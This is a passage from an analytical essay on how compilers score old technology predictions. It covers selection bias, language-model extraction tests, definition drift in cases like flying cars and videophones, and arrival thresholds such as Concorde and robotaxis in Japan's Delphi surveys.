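This design is much better than collecting famous blunders, but it doesn't remove all selection by outcome. Chris-Lons, a reader of Karnofsky's essay, suggested that only fairly good futurists could have become the Big Three, since they probably received that honour decades after much of their work. A writer whose imagined future looked less plausible over time might have dropped out of the canon. Chris-Lons was not certain of this, and Heinlein's poor record counts against a strong version of it. If the effect exists, it makes the failure rate among the three too low.

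The missing two-thirds of the nonfiction may also differ from the third that Arb searched, because Arb depended on digital copies. *What Library Digitization Leaves Out* (Price 2020) reports that English novels from the late 1830s were more likely to have digital copies if men wrote them or if they came out in several volumes. Similar patterns probably affect nonfiction. These patterns do not show which way Arb's sample is biased, although an essay whose forecasts later looked striking is probably easier to find online than a forgotten one.

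Even after Arb had the texts, the choice of which predictions to include had a large effect on Asimov's error rate. He made 52 predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead and had a clear outcome, and 29 of them (56%) were wrong. Among those about what technology would be able to do, rather than its effects on the economy and culture, 4 of 15 (27%) were wrong. The same restriction lowers Clarke's error rate only from 53% to 49%. Clarke made 325 of the three writers' 458 predictions, counting the ambiguous ones, so a pooled rate mostly reflects his accuracy.

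An author's error rate also differs from the rate at which predicted technologies fail to arrive. Heinlein correctly predicted that there would be no time travel, which counts as a success in a study of his judgement even though no technology arrived. Calculating the share of predicted technologies that never arrive from Arb's data requires first removing all predictions that something would *not* be built, whether they were right or wrong.

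A compiler can also choose people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists instead of relying on memory. A programmer used the list in 2022 and considered 14 people, but set six aside, for instance because they were too obscure or had made few predictions that could be checked yet. Of the other eight, only Ray Kurzweil, Michio Kaku and Patrick Dixon had made enough concrete predictions to receive a percentage score. They were right 7%, 3% and 10% of the time, respectively. The other five were too vague, looked too far ahead or left too few predictions to rate, which presumably made them harder to prove wrong.

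The choice of texts varied by forecaster. For Kaku, the programmer scored one book from the beginning to somewhere in the middle, to avoid picking out the worst parts. For Kurzweil, the programmer used a Wikipedia list that other people had compiled later and that omitted several well-known predictions.

All the futurists did badly, so the programmer added some better performers from memory to see what they did differently, and warned that this could bias the results. The additions included the engineer Steve Yegge, with 4.5 out of 9, and the economist Bryan Caplan, with 23 out of 23. This is a reasonable way to compare forecasting methods, but it would distort a base rate. Kurzweil was right on 4 of 59 predictions, or 7%. Adding Yegge and Caplan raises the combined rate to 31.5 of 91, or 35%. Caplan also won most of his bets by betting against dramatic change, so his record includes few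 technologies that arrived.

### Language models as readers

Arb's study took about eight person-weeks, which helps to explain why few people have repeated it. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report* (2025), Spicer tested whether language models could do the extraction and scoring. The test used a single newspaper article by Asimov. Arb had found 14 predictions in it, and in a typical run the model found 15. Spicer matched ten of these with Arb's, and the model scored seven of the ten the same as Arb had.

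The model missed four of the Asimov predictions that Arb listed. Two concerned fertility and population policy, which it may have left out as unrelated to technology. The others were a space station and a return to the moon "in force", which Spicer thinks the model combined with similar predictions about space. The model also split some of the predictions on Arb's list into several more specific ones. Both lists can accurately reflect what Asimov wrote and still give different failure rates, because they contain different numbers of predictions.

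The number of predictions found also changed from run to run. OpenAI's GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 in the same article, even on settings meant to make its answers repeatable, and OpenAI's o1 found between 12 and 17. If an article contains five failed predictions and every run finds all five, the failure rate is 42% when the model finds 12 predictions in total and 29% when it finds 17. OpenAI has since replaced both models with far stronger ones, which may well be more consistent.

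Spicer did not try to automate collecting the texts, which had taken Arb about five of the eight weeks. Automated reading makes it practical to score hundreds of documents, but somebody still has to choose them. Language models are also trained on text that records how the twentieth century turned out, so they can be as prone as human readers to pick out the predictions that came true.

### Fashion in what gets listed

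Even a committee that meets on schedule and follows the same procedure each time will list different technologies in different decades. Two researchers at NISTEP counted the topics in the Japanese surveys that contained the term "AI" or its Japanese equivalent. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, give these figures for the fourth to twelfth surveys:

| Survey year | 1987 | 1992 | 1997 | 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 | 2025 |
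|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics mentioning AI | 13 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 29 | 44 |

Differences in survey length explain little of the change in the number of AI topics. AI topics made up 1.2% of the 1987 survey, 0.1% of the 2005 survey and 5.3% of the 2025 survey. Kishimoto and Tomizawa connect the two peaks with the AI booms that began around 1980 and 2010, since panels settle their topics a few years before publication. A keyword search misses technologies that went by another name, so finding no AI topics in the 2010 survey doesn't prove that the panel ignored everything we would now call AI.

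A reference class drawn from the 2010 survey would have contained no topic that mentioned AI, shortly before the field's most productive period so far. The 2025 survey includes topics on a general-purpose AI that outperforms experts and on measures for dealing with an AI that surpasses humans. A technology's absence from a list written in advance may therefore reflect only the panel's interests that year.

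Topics in other fields also move up and down the rankings. In 2019, the experts gave an ultralight sensor for detecting infections an importance score of 1.00. In a follow-up survey in 2021, during the pandemic, it scored 1.44 and ranked sixth. Koiwai (2026) notes that only one of the five most important topics in the latest survey was in the top ten in 2021. Recycling materials in battery production now ranks first, and three of the other four concern floods or severe weather.

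The organisers deliberately seek out current interests. NISTEP emphasised data science, networks and services when it chose the 932 topics of the tenth survey, because information technology had been developing quickly, according to NISTEP's *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*. It has also set up a yearly poll asking experts which technologies have their attention, to help prepare the next list. The poll that began in December 2020 received 984 answers, according to NISTEP. This makes sense for a survey meant to guide research policy, but it means that the mix of technologies on the list reflects what is attracting attention when the list is written.

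The mix of fields in a list affects its base rate because predictions fail more often in some fields than in others. Yokoo reports low realisation rates for transport and energy and high rates for health and the environment. Suppose, for illustration, that 45% of transport and energy topics never arrive, against 20% of health topics. A list with 70% health topics and 30% transport and energy topics will have a non-arrival rate of 27.5%. Reversing the proportions raises the rate to 37.5%. A forecaster can correct for this by calculating the rate within each field and stating the weights used to combine the rates. Pooling several decades of surveys also evens out changes in which fields were fashionable, but it counts the same technologies repeatedly.

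### Counting each technology once

Between 1987 and 2001, four surveys in a row listed a "hybrid" artificial intelligence that would join computer chips to living cells. These four entries describe one idea but make up nearly a tenth of all the AI topics from those years. Large amorphous-silicon solar cells with an efficiency above 20% appeared in every survey from the fourth to the eighth, and experts preparing the ninth still judged them unrealised. Preventing tumours from spreading to other parts of the body appeared in every survey from the second to the fifth. Three of those four surveys listed it under both medicine and life science, so it accounts for seven entries.

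Suppose a compiler pools five surveys of ten entries each. One unrealised technology appears in all five, and the other 45 entries describe 45 different technologies, nine of them unrealised. Counting every entry gives 5 + 9 = 14 failures in 50, or 28%, while counting each technology once gives 1 + 9 = 10 failures in 46, or 22%.

Merging lowers the rate here because the only technology repeated was one that failed. Panels also repeat topics that later succeed. Nationwide emergency medical services appeared in four of the first five surveys and now mostly exist. But people stop predicting a technology once it exists, and Yokoo notes that most of the failed topics had appeared in more than one survey.

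Repetition has the same effect as a retention ratio. If the average failed technology appears m times and the average successful one k times, the odds of failure among entries are m/k times the odds among technologies. About 30% of the entries in the first five Japanese surveys were unrealised. If each unrealised technology had appeared twice on average and each realised one 1.2 times, only about 20% of the separate technologies would be unrealised. These averages are invented, and finding the real ones would require matching more than 4,000 entries by hand.

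Compilers can also merge too many entries. The third survey, in 1982, listed amorphous-silicon solar cells with an efficiency above 8%, and these came into use. A compiler who merged every solar-cell topic into one unrealised entry would lose that success. A workable rule is to merge two entries only if the same invention would fulfil both, and to keep the earlier date.

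## Deciding what the predicted technology was

After merging duplicates, a compiler still has to decide what each prediction was about. The American engineer Moulton Taylor first flew his Aerocar, a road car with wings, in 1949. The prediction of flying cars had therefore come true by 1949 if it meant a car that can fly, but it still hasn't come true if it meant that ordinary people fly to work. Definition drift is a change, between prediction and scoring, in what people take a technology's name to mean, and it can change whether a prediction is scored as true without anyone noticing.

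### Form, function and purpose

A compiler can describe a flying car by its form (a car that flies), its function (private point-to-point air travel) or its purpose (escaping traffic). A technology can fit any one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

Predictions are easy to score by the form of the technology. Two scorers can agree on whether a vehicle both drives on roads and flies, and neither can stretch that description much after learning the outcome. But scoring by form gives full credit to a clumsy machine that almost nobody wanted, and it can count a prediction as failed because of an engineering detail that its author would have been willing to drop.

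Defining a predicted technology by its function is usually closer to what readers of the prediction hoped for, and it leaves engineers free to find a better design. But a function stated too loosely can describe something that already existed. In the 1950s a rich person could already travel privately from point to point by helicopter, so the function of a flying car has to include whatever was new about it, such as a price that an ordinary commuter could afford.

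Purpose matters most to anyone interested in how a technology changes society. If every household owned a flying car but people sat in traffic jams above the city, most of the promised benefit would be missing. But predictions are hard to score by purpose, because many things can serve the same purpose, including some that aren't technologies, such as moving next door to the office to avoid traffic. Many predictors also never state the purpose, so the scorer has to guess it while already knowing how things turned out.

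The best protection against hindsight is to define the predicted technology from the original wording before looking at outcomes. The compiler copies out the prediction with its date and the surrounding paragraph, then lists every condition in it, such as a material, size, price or group of users. If the wording supports two readings, the compiler scores both to show how much the ambiguity matters. Because many outcomes are already well known, it helps if one person writes the definitions from the old document and another does the scoring. If a prediction only names a technology, as in "flying cars by 2000", the name should mean what it meant to readers at the time.

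### The flying car

For most of the twentieth century, "flying car" meant a single vehicle that could both drive on roads and fly. In February 1917, the aviation pioneer Glenn Curtiss exhibited one in New York that had an aluminium car body and detachable wings and tail. According to Plane & Pilot's *Plane Facts*, it reportedly made a few short hops before the First World War stopped its development.

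In the 1930s, vehicles that could both fly and travel on roads attracted serious backers. A subsidiary of the Pitcairn company built and flew one, a two-seat autogiro (an aircraft held up by an unpowered rotor), under a 1935 contract from the US Bureau of Air Commerce. According to HistoryNet, the car maker Studebaker considered producing another, Waldo Waterman's Arrowbile, until the approach of war ended the plan.

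Two designs won certificates from the Civil Aeronautics Administration, the forerunner of the Federal Aviation Administration. Robert Fulton's Airphibian, which flew in 1946, had to leave its wings behind to drive on the road. Taylor's Aerocar towed its wings as a trailer, and its owner could convert it in less than 15 minutes. Taylor demonstrated it to investors in December 1949 by driving it a few miles to the next town and flying it back. The Aerocar received its certificate in 1956, but Taylor built only six and never found a way to mass-produce it, according to History Facts.

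A 1920 prediction of "a car that flies" had come true by 1956 if the arrival criterion counts six Aerocars as enough. A prediction of everyday private flight had not come true, because an Aerocar owner still needed a pilot's licence and a runway.

Companies now use the name "flying car" for other things. XPeng, a Chinese company, uses it for a modular system made up of a road vehicle and a separate aircraft (Lim, 2025, *Xpeng aiming to begin mass production of its two-vehicle Aeroht modular flying car system*). XPeng told Euronews that the system could launch within months (*Flying cars could launch in China in months, says Xpeng*, 2026). A launch would produce many headlines about flying cars finally arriving, although the road vehicle itself would not fly.

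The Californian company Alef has a single vehicle that both drives and flies, which is closer to the old meaning. *Alef welcomes Tesla to the electric flying car race* (Johnson, 2026) distinguishes a flying car from an eVTOL, an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically, because a flying car can also drive and park like any other car. But Alef recently called Tesla's new Roadster the second flying car in history, after its own, which leaves out the Airphibian and the Aerocar.

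Electric air taxis come closer to the flying car's function, though they are not cars. By December 2026, their developers had flown real routes but collected no fares, and the FAA had certified none of the aircraft, according to AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026). The two leading American developers, Joby and Archer, have both postponed their first passenger operations to 2027 (Ryan, *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*, 2026).

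The company EHang has flown more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in Hefei, China. *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (Yan, 2026) describes them as groundwork for a commercial service. *The flying taxi has been "five years away"* (Moran, 2026) explains that the operating certificates allow one passenger at a time to circle inside a fixed zone and land on the pad they left from. The flights therefore function as an amusement ride, although the aircraft could serve as a taxi.

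Moran also reports that EHang's operators began selling these flights to the public in March 2026, after the company told investors that they would. But Wu (2026), in *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*, reports that the Hefei site was still running trials in mid-July and had no permission to sell tickets to the public. EHang was still waiting for permission in late August. Its chief executive blamed the delay on regulators' caution after a June accident involving a different kind of aircraft. A compiler who trusted the company's announcement would have recorded an arrival several months before anyone could confirm one.

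Dubai's planned air taxi service is the best test of purpose. Inspectors have certified the take-off and landing sites at both ends of its first route, between the international airport and Dubai Marina, but regulators haven't yet approved Joby's aircraft. The flight should take less than 10 minutes, compared with about 35 by road (Browning, 2026, *Dubai certifies second vertiport for Joby air taxi service*). The city had hoped to open the service in 2026 but now aims to start with two aircraft in the first half of 2027 (Christou, 2026, *Dubai targets first half of 2027 for commercial air taxi launch*).

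Passengers on that route would escape the traffic, but the Marina site can handle at most 84,000 passengers a year, or about 230 a day, so nearly everyone else in Dubai would still face it.

### The videophone

AT&T, which then ran most of the American telephone system, tried several times to sell video calls. Its first two-way video telephone, the Ikonophone of 1930, was only used inside the company's own offices, according to Big Think. In 1964 AT&T showed the Picturephone at the New York World's Fair and opened public booths in New York, Chicago and Washington. A three-minute call cost between $16 and $27, and Digital Trends puts the higher price at $223 in today's money.

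In 1970 AT&T began offering Picturephone, a video-calling service for homes and offices, starting in Pittsburgh. According to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, each connection needed three pairs of wires instead of one, with an amplifier every mile, and customers couldn't make long-distance calls. Company officials predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975 and a million by 1980. The service peaked at about 500 subscribers and had faded away by 1974.

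Fifty years after the Pittsburgh launch, Young (2020), in *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist*, contrasted the Picturephone with the easy access to video calls through FaceTime and Zoom. In 2026 video calling is an ordinary feature of phones and laptops that people buy mainly for other reasons. Hundreds of millions of people own a device that does a videophone's job, although hardly anyone owns one called a "videophone".

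The prediction therefore came true if it is judged by function. It came true in 1970 and then stopped being true if it is judged by form, because AT&T's device was a special telephone on the telephone network. It is harder to judge by purpose. According to NYU Poly Archives' *The Genesis of the Picturephone*, AT&T wanted the Picturephone to start a second communications revolution as large as the telephone's and to keep the company in the lead. Video calls belong to a revolution of about that size, but AT&T didn't lead it. AT&T also expected the videophone to replace the voice telephone by the 1970s, but people still make voice calls.

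A compiler who searches for products by name could soon record the flying car as an arrival, because manufacturers now use that name for a different kind of machine. The compiler could also record the videophone as a failure, because people make video calls but no longer use the word. Both entries would be wrong if the predictions concerned function.

### A moving bar and a borrowed name

Definition drift inflates the non-arrival rate when people start requiring more of a technology after an early version exists. Once the early version seems ordinary, they stop counting it as a "real" example, and a prediction that came true as written looks unfulfilled. Drift lowers the rate when a different product takes the old name and a scorer counts it as fulfilling the old prediction.

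Suppose 14 of the 20 technologies on a list arrived as originally worded and six did not, so the non-arrival rate is 30%. If a scorer applies today's higher standards to three of the successes and counts them as failures, the rate rises to 45%. If the scorer instead counts two of the failures as successes because new products have taken their names, the rate falls to 20%. A scorer who makes both mistakes gets 35%, which is close to the correct 30% even though five of the 20 scores are wrong.

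Drift is usually hard to document because people rarely write down what they mean by a name each time they use it. Japan's Delphi surveys are an exception, since each one restated its topics in a full sentence. Yokoo traces the wording of the solar-cell topics:

| Survey | What the topic required | Forecast date | Outcome by 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | A solar-cell material with an efficiency above 20% | 1984 | Realised |
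| 1977 | The same efficiency at a thousandth of the current price or less | 1995 | Not marked as realised |
| 1982 | Amorphous silicon cells above 8%, in practical use | 1990 | Realised |
| 1987 and 1992 | Large amorphous silicon cells above 20%, in practical use | 1998, then 2004 | Unrealised |
| 2010 | Cheap, large thin-film cells of 20% or more, in any material | 2019, with general use by 2027 | Still open |

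Amorphous silicon has no regular crystal structure, so manufacturers can deposit it in thin, cheap layers, but it converts less sunlight than crystalline silicon. In 1987 the panel raised the efficiency target for amorphous silicon from 8% to 20% and added a size requirement. Someone who remembers only the later wording will conclude that experts kept promising a solar cell that never arrived, even though their first target and their 8% target for amorphous silicon were both met.

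The 2010 panel dropped the material from the definition, so a cell made of something else could now fulfil the prediction, but it still specified a thin film. Ordinary crystalline silicon solar panels, the most successful solar technology on the market, now exceed 20% efficiency, but they use thicker wafers and wouldn't count under the exact wording. Judged by function, the prediction has come true, because solar power is now cheap and efficient.

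A research ministry has good reason to raise the standard, because it wants to know what comes next. This causes problems only when someone judges the earlier forecast by the standard in the latest topic.

The traffic-control topics changed even more. In 1971 and 1977 the panels wanted an integrated system to smooth traffic flow in metropolitan areas, for example those with more than a million people. In 1982 they lowered that figure to half a million and asked for the system to be widely used. In 1987 and 1992 the system also had to track the number, types and density of vehicles. By 2005 the panel had switched to managing travel demand, and the ninth survey divided the subject into separate topics, including automatic driving on expressways, signals coordinated with car engines, and working at home.

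Yokoo treats every version of the traffic control topic as unrealised except the 1982 one, which the evaluators judged partially realised. That is odd, because the 1982 version covered more cities than the two before it. The system may have developed in a way that matched the later wording better, or different evaluators may have read similar sentences differently. Either way, the scores don't depend only on how demanding the topics were.

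If a predicted technology is described by its purpose, very different technologies can fit the description. For example, working at home appears on a list of traffic topics, and an employee who joins a meeting by video call avoids traffic completely. If the purpose of the flying car was to avoid traffic, the videophone has partly fulfilled it.

In 2022 the Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research body, rescored 1,596 topics from the fifth to seventh surveys for NISTEP. Its *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2022) distinguishes topics that a panel had repeated unchanged from those where it had raised the target or moved to a later stage, such as from practical use to widespread use. Other compilers could use the same rule, so that an earlier success still counts after a panel raises the target.

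The same evaluators could classify a topic as partially realised if its definition was unclear but it had come true to some extent. This rule has the opposite effect, because a vague topic can earn partial credit in more ways than a precise one. The evaluators judged about 70% of the topics to be realised or partially realised. To learn how much of that figure depends on vague wording, a compiler would need to count the topics classified under this rule separately.

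### When another technology does the job

In 1982 a Japanese panel predicted an international data network that would reach almost every country and connect directly to Japan's own network. In 1992 another panel predicted nearly the same thing but specified that the network would use ISDN, a standard for sending voice and data digitally over telephone lines. The internet came to provide these connections instead. Yokoo lists the 1982 topic as realised and the 1992 topic as unrealised, with "alternative technology" as the reason.

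The second panel made the more informative prediction but got the worse score. Panels that described network services by what they would do, such as booking hotels abroad or searching an electronic library, also did well without mentioning the internet. Scoring by form therefore penalises specific predictions, and a list of detailed engineering predictions will show more failures than a list of loosely described services, even if both sets of forecasters foresaw the same future.

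A 1987 topic predicted the widespread use of electronic newspapers sent by satellite or terrestrial broadcast and scrambled to keep out people who hadn't paid. The evaluators marked it unrealised, citing low demand. But many people now pay to read newspapers on a screen, with passwords instead of scrambling. Demand was low only for the broadcast version, presumably because readers had the web. Similarly, car navigation based on a fibre-optic gyrocompass, which uses light to sense turning, lost to an alternative that also gives drivers directions.

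If a predicted design fails but a rival does the same job, whether to count it among the technologies that never arrived depends on the question. An investor in ISDN equipment, or an official deciding whether to fund it, wants to know how often a particular design fails, so they should count it as a failure even if the rival succeeds. For someone asking whether people will ever be able to do a certain thing, the rival's success should count as an arrival.

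Scoring by function would cut the unrealised share of the fourth survey from 34% to about 24% if the alternatives that experts blamed for about 30% of failures all supplied the original function. Some alternatives probably supplied only part of it, which would make the cut smaller. But the newspaper case suggests that evaluators attributed some substitutions to low demand, which would make the cut larger.

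A useful test is whether people who wanted the original would still want it once they had the substitute. Few newspaper readers with a web subscription would also pay for a satellite version. But plenty of people with a video-calling app would still like a flying car, because video calls replace only some trips (not holidays, for example) and leave most of the car's function unfulfilled.

### Splitting and lumping

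A compiler can also change the rate by deciding how many technologies a prediction contains. They can split a prediction into parts and score each one, or lump related predictions or conditions into a single case. The rule of merging entries that the same invention would fulfil deals with exact repeats but doesn't settle how to treat a prediction with several conditions.

AT&T's plans for the Picturephone included a working video telephone, a service for homes and offices, 100,000 subscribers by 1975 and a million by 1980. Two of these four predictions came true when counted separately, but a single prediction that required all four would count as a failure.

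Lumping conditions in this way always makes success less likely. If a prediction has four independent conditions, each with an 80% chance of coming true, all four will come true only about 41% of the time. The non-arrival rate is 20% if the compiler scores the conditions separately and about 59% if the compiler requires all four to come true. Real conditions tend to succeed or fail together, so the gap is usually smaller, but a compiler who lumps the detailed predictions and splits the simple ones can still produce a large difference.

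The unrealised share of the solar-cell topics in the first five surveys depends on how a compiler counts them, even when the facts are agreed. If each topic is a separate entry, three of the five are unrealised, or 60%. Merging the identical topics from 1987 and 1992 leaves two of four unrealised, or 50%. Treating all the topics as one technology gives 0% with the 1971 wording and 100% with the 1992 wording.

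Splitting also affects how much each technology counts. If one compiler lists "flying car" once and another lists a roadable aircraft, a personal aircraft and an air taxi, the same idea gets three times the weight in the second list. It is safer to split only where the original author made separate claims, and to give the parts a combined weight of one when calculating the rate for the whole list.

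The choice between form, function and purpose can matter even more. The table below describes six predictions from this section in each of these ways. A technology counts as having arrived if a working version, as described, has ever existed. Most of the purposes are reasonable guesses at what the predictors wanted.

| Prediction | By form | By function | By purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying car | Arrived (a car that flies) | Not arrived (private flights for ordinary commuters) | Not arrived (escaping traffic) |
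| Videophone | Arrived (a telephone with a screen) | Arrived (seeing the person one calls) | Not arrived (replacing the voice call) |
| Large 20% amorphous silicon cell | Not arrived | Arrived (efficient solar panels) | Not arrived (replacing power from fuel) |
| Worldwide ISDN | Not arrived | Arrived (data links to nearly every country) | Arrived (easy use of foreign databases) |
| Broadcast electronic newspaper | Not arrived | Arrived (a newspaper on a screen) | Arrived (news without paper) |
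| Gyrocompass car navigation | Not arrived | Arrived (directions while driving) | Arrived (not getting lost) |
| **Share not arrived** | **67%** | **17%** | **50%** |

The six cases were chosen to illustrate substitution and drift, so these percentages are useless as base rates. They show only how much the description of a technology can change the result when the history stays the same. The purpose column is the easiest to change. If the videophone's purpose was to let distant relatives see each other, it arrived, and the share in that column falls to 33%.

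A forecaster should score past technologies by the same kind of description used to define the technology being forecast. Open Philanthropy and the Forecasting Research Institute both define AGI by function, meaning the tasks it can do and what it costs. In this table, pairing such a definition with a base rate scored by form would make non-arrival look four times as likely as pairing it with one scored by function.

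## Deciding what counts as arrival: prototypes, niche use and withdrawn products

Moulton Taylor's Aerocar matched the old description of a flying car exactly, but Taylor built only six. Even after settling what a prediction described, a compiler needs an arrival criterion, which is a rule for how many examples must exist, who must be using them, and for how long. The choice of criterion can greatly change the non-arrival rate. For one Japanese survey, the same expert verdicts give an unrealised share of 32% under a lenient criterion and 90% under a strict one.

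### Five thresholds

The least demanding criterion for arrival is a demonstration of the principle, such as an experiment that produces the effect the technology would depend on. The next is a working prototype that does the whole job, whatever it costs. A first sale requires a customer outside the developer to pay for the technology. Lasting niche use requires a limited group to keep using it for years, and widespread use requires most of the intended users to adopt it.

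A technology that meets one of these thresholds has nearly always met the easier ones, so the non-arrival rate rises as the compiler chooses a stricter threshold. Suppose that of 20 predicted technologies, 18 work in principle, 16 have had a prototype, 13 have had a paying customer, 10 have kept a niche and 6 are in widespread use. The non-arrival rate is then 10%, 20%, 35%, 50% or 70%, depending on the threshold.

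Most predictions don't say what would count as arrival, but the topics in Japan's Delphi surveys usually do. Each topic ends in a set phrase for one of four stages: elucidation (scientists understand how something works), development (the technology exists), practical use or diffusion. In 2022 the Institute for Future Engineering told its evaluators to grade each topic against that phrase.

The table matches these stages to the thresholds and applies them to two technologies. Niche use counts as lasting if it continues for ten years.

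| Threshold | Nearest Japanese stage | Supersonic airliner | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle shown | Elucidation | Met in 1947 | Met |
| Working prototype | Development | Met in 1968 | Met |
| First sale | Practical use | Met in 1976 | Met by 2020 |
| Lasting niche use | Practical use | Met in 1986 | Open until 2030 |
| Widespread use | Diffusion | Never met | Not met in late 2026 |

The match is imprecise in places. An elucidation topic requires an explanation, which may come long before or after anyone demonstrates a useful effect. "Practical use" covers both a first sale and a lasting niche, because the phrase doesn't specify a minimum number of users or duration of use.

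A base rate taken from a whole survey mixes several thresholds for arrival. In an earlier study, the Institute for Future Engineering sorted the topics of the first five surveys by stage. Between the 1971 and 1992 surveys, the share of topics about elucidation rose from 1% to 6%, development fell from 37% to 27%, practical use fell from 43% to 40%, and diffusion rose from 19% to 27%.

### Supersonic airliners

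Concorde, a joint British and French project, carried paying passengers from January 1976 to October 2003. Only British Airways and Air France bought it, and 14 aircraft entered service. A Soviet rival, the Tu-144, carried passengers for less than a year. No airline has flown passengers faster than sound since Concorde retired.

Supersonic passenger flights were available in 1990 but are not today. Two people scoring an old prediction of them can agree on every date and still disagree about whether it came true, because one may count any technology that was ever in service and the other only those still in use.

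How a compiler classifies withdrawn products can change the non-arrival rate substantially if the list contains several of them. Suppose 12 of 20 technologies are in use, three reached the market and later disappeared, and five never had a customer. The non-arrival rate is 25% if the compiler counts the withdrawn products as arrivals and 40% if the compiler counts only technologies still in use.

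An estimate of permanent non-arrival needs the first of these rules. The formula P(arrived by t) = (1 − π) × G(t) treats arrival as an event that happens once and can't be reversed, so G never falls. The share of technologies in current use can fall, as it did when Concorde retired in 2003. Concorde also showed that engineers could build a supersonic airliner and that some people would pay to fly in one, which is still true after its retirement.

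Some forecasters have good reason to care about withdrawal, though. A list that scored Concorde as a plain success would have misled a planner in 1970 who wanted to know whether supersonic flight would change business travel. The compiler can serve both kinds of forecaster by recording when a product was first sold, when it was withdrawn and why. A product that disappears because something better replaces it, as the telegram did, is a poor example of failure under any rule.

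Requiring a minimum period of use is another way to handle short-lived products. A ten-year rule would count Concorde, which flew for 27 years, and exclude AT&T's Picturephone, which faded away about four years after its launch. But under this rule, a compiler can't yet score a technology introduced less than ten years ago that is still in use, however many people use it.

### Robotaxis

That is roughly the position of the robotaxi, a taxi that drives itself. Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, has offered driverless rides to the public since 2020. In February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas. By the end of October it was operating in 15 American cities and planned to open in 15 more, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026).

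Whether robotaxis count as widely used depends on what their ridership is compared with. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses the state regulator's data to count 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day. California has about 39 million residents, so at that pace the average resident takes one ride every two years, and by that measure robotaxis are still a niche service.

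Robotaxis look more established when measured by their share of the taxi business. *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports an estimate by the data firm YipitData that they took 15% of the value of ride orders in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix. In other places they may be missing altogether. Waymo planned to start commercial service in London in September 2026, but *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026) reports that the company still had no London permit in the middle of that month. *Are robotaxis finally here?* (Domonoske and Schmitz, 2026) concludes that the long-promised future has arrived, "but only in some cities."

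A criterion of "widespread use" therefore needs a place, a unit and a number. Robotaxis would pass a rule requiring a tenth of ride-hailing spending in three large cities but fail one requiring a tenth of all American car journeys. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, so the service would look almost twice as useful if the unit were all miles driven rather than miles with a passenger.

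Even the date of arrival in a single city can be unclear. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that from 14 October anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a driverless ride. But the company had opened its service in those cities earlier in the year and already carried hundreds of thousands of riders there. One compiler might use the opening date, and another the date the general public got access.

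Some scorers would also require a technology to be profitable. Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo, took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion, according to Hong. Other businesses in the division account for some of that loss, but Waymo also relies on outside money, including a $16 billion funding round in February and a $5 billion loan in October. Profit is a sensible criterion for an investor but a poor test of whether a technology exists. Concorde would arguably fail it too, because the British and French governments paid to develop it.

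Quartz's list of failed predictions included fully self-driving cars. That prediction is still unmet if it meant a private car that could drive itself anywhere. But many people can now buy a driverless ride from door to door, so if the prediction meant that, the technology should count as having arrived under any threshold no stricter than first sale.

### Twenty years after the Japanese surveys

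About twenty years after each of the first five Japanese surveys, experts graded its topics as fully realised, partially realised or not realised. The Institute for Future Engineering reports the results, so readers can calculate the share of unrealised topics with and without the partially realised ones.

| Survey | Year graded | Fully realised | Partially realised | Unrealised, if partial counts as arrival | Unrealised, if partial doesn't count |
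|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 72% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 79% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 80% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 84% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 90% |

The unrealised share is between 16% and 36% if partial realisation counts as arrival, and between 72% and 90% if it doesn't. Other accounts of the 2004 grading give an unrealised share of about 34% for the 1987 survey instead of 29%, but this five-point difference is small compared with the 55 points in the partial category.

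Whether the forecasts seem to have got worse also depends on whether partial cases count as arrivals. If they do, the 1992 survey did slightly better than the 1971 survey, with 32% unrealised against 36%, but if they don't, it did much worse, with 90% against 72%.

The change in stages can explain only some of the fall in full realisation from 28% to 10%. Even if every fully realised topic in the 1971 survey had been a development topic, the drop in the share of such topics from 37% to 27% would account for only about eight of the 18 percentage points. A better explanation is that the topics became harder. The institute classed topics as short-range if experts had expected them within about ten years. These made up 24% of the 1971 topics but less than 2% of the 1992 topics. Yokoo found that topics expected early generally had high realisation rates.

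### What "partially realised" means

According to Yokoo, the official definition covers topics where only some of what was described has happened, and topics that look realised from some points of view but not from others. The twelve expert panels that applied this definition in 2009 could give the same grade to a technology that almost met its description and to one that barely existed.

Yokoo lists thirteen topics from the 1992 survey as examples of technologies that arrived more than five years earlier than expected. The panels had graded all thirteen as only partially realised, so under a strict criterion none had arrived. The thirteen included AI that mimics the brain's thought process, an interface connecting the brain directly to a computer, and tourist trips around the earth by spaceship. By 2009 a few very rich people had paid to visit the International Space Station, so space tourism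 had reached a first sale and perhaps a niche. Another topic was a combined human effort that would help to balance the earth's heat budget, and it is hard to see what threshold that had met.

In its 2022 re-evaluation, the Institute for Future Engineering divided partial realisation into three types:

- the topic had several components, and some of them were realised;
- the definition was unclear, but the topic had come true to some extent;
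- the topic had come true in part, though not completely.

These types need different treatment. If some components of a topic have succeeded and others haven't, the compiler can split the topic and score each component, with weights that add up to one. If the topic is unclear because the question defined it badly, it belongs with the cases that nobody can score. Only the last type, in which everyone was predicted to use a technology that now has a small niche, depends mainly on the threshold, because the prediction has come true in part.

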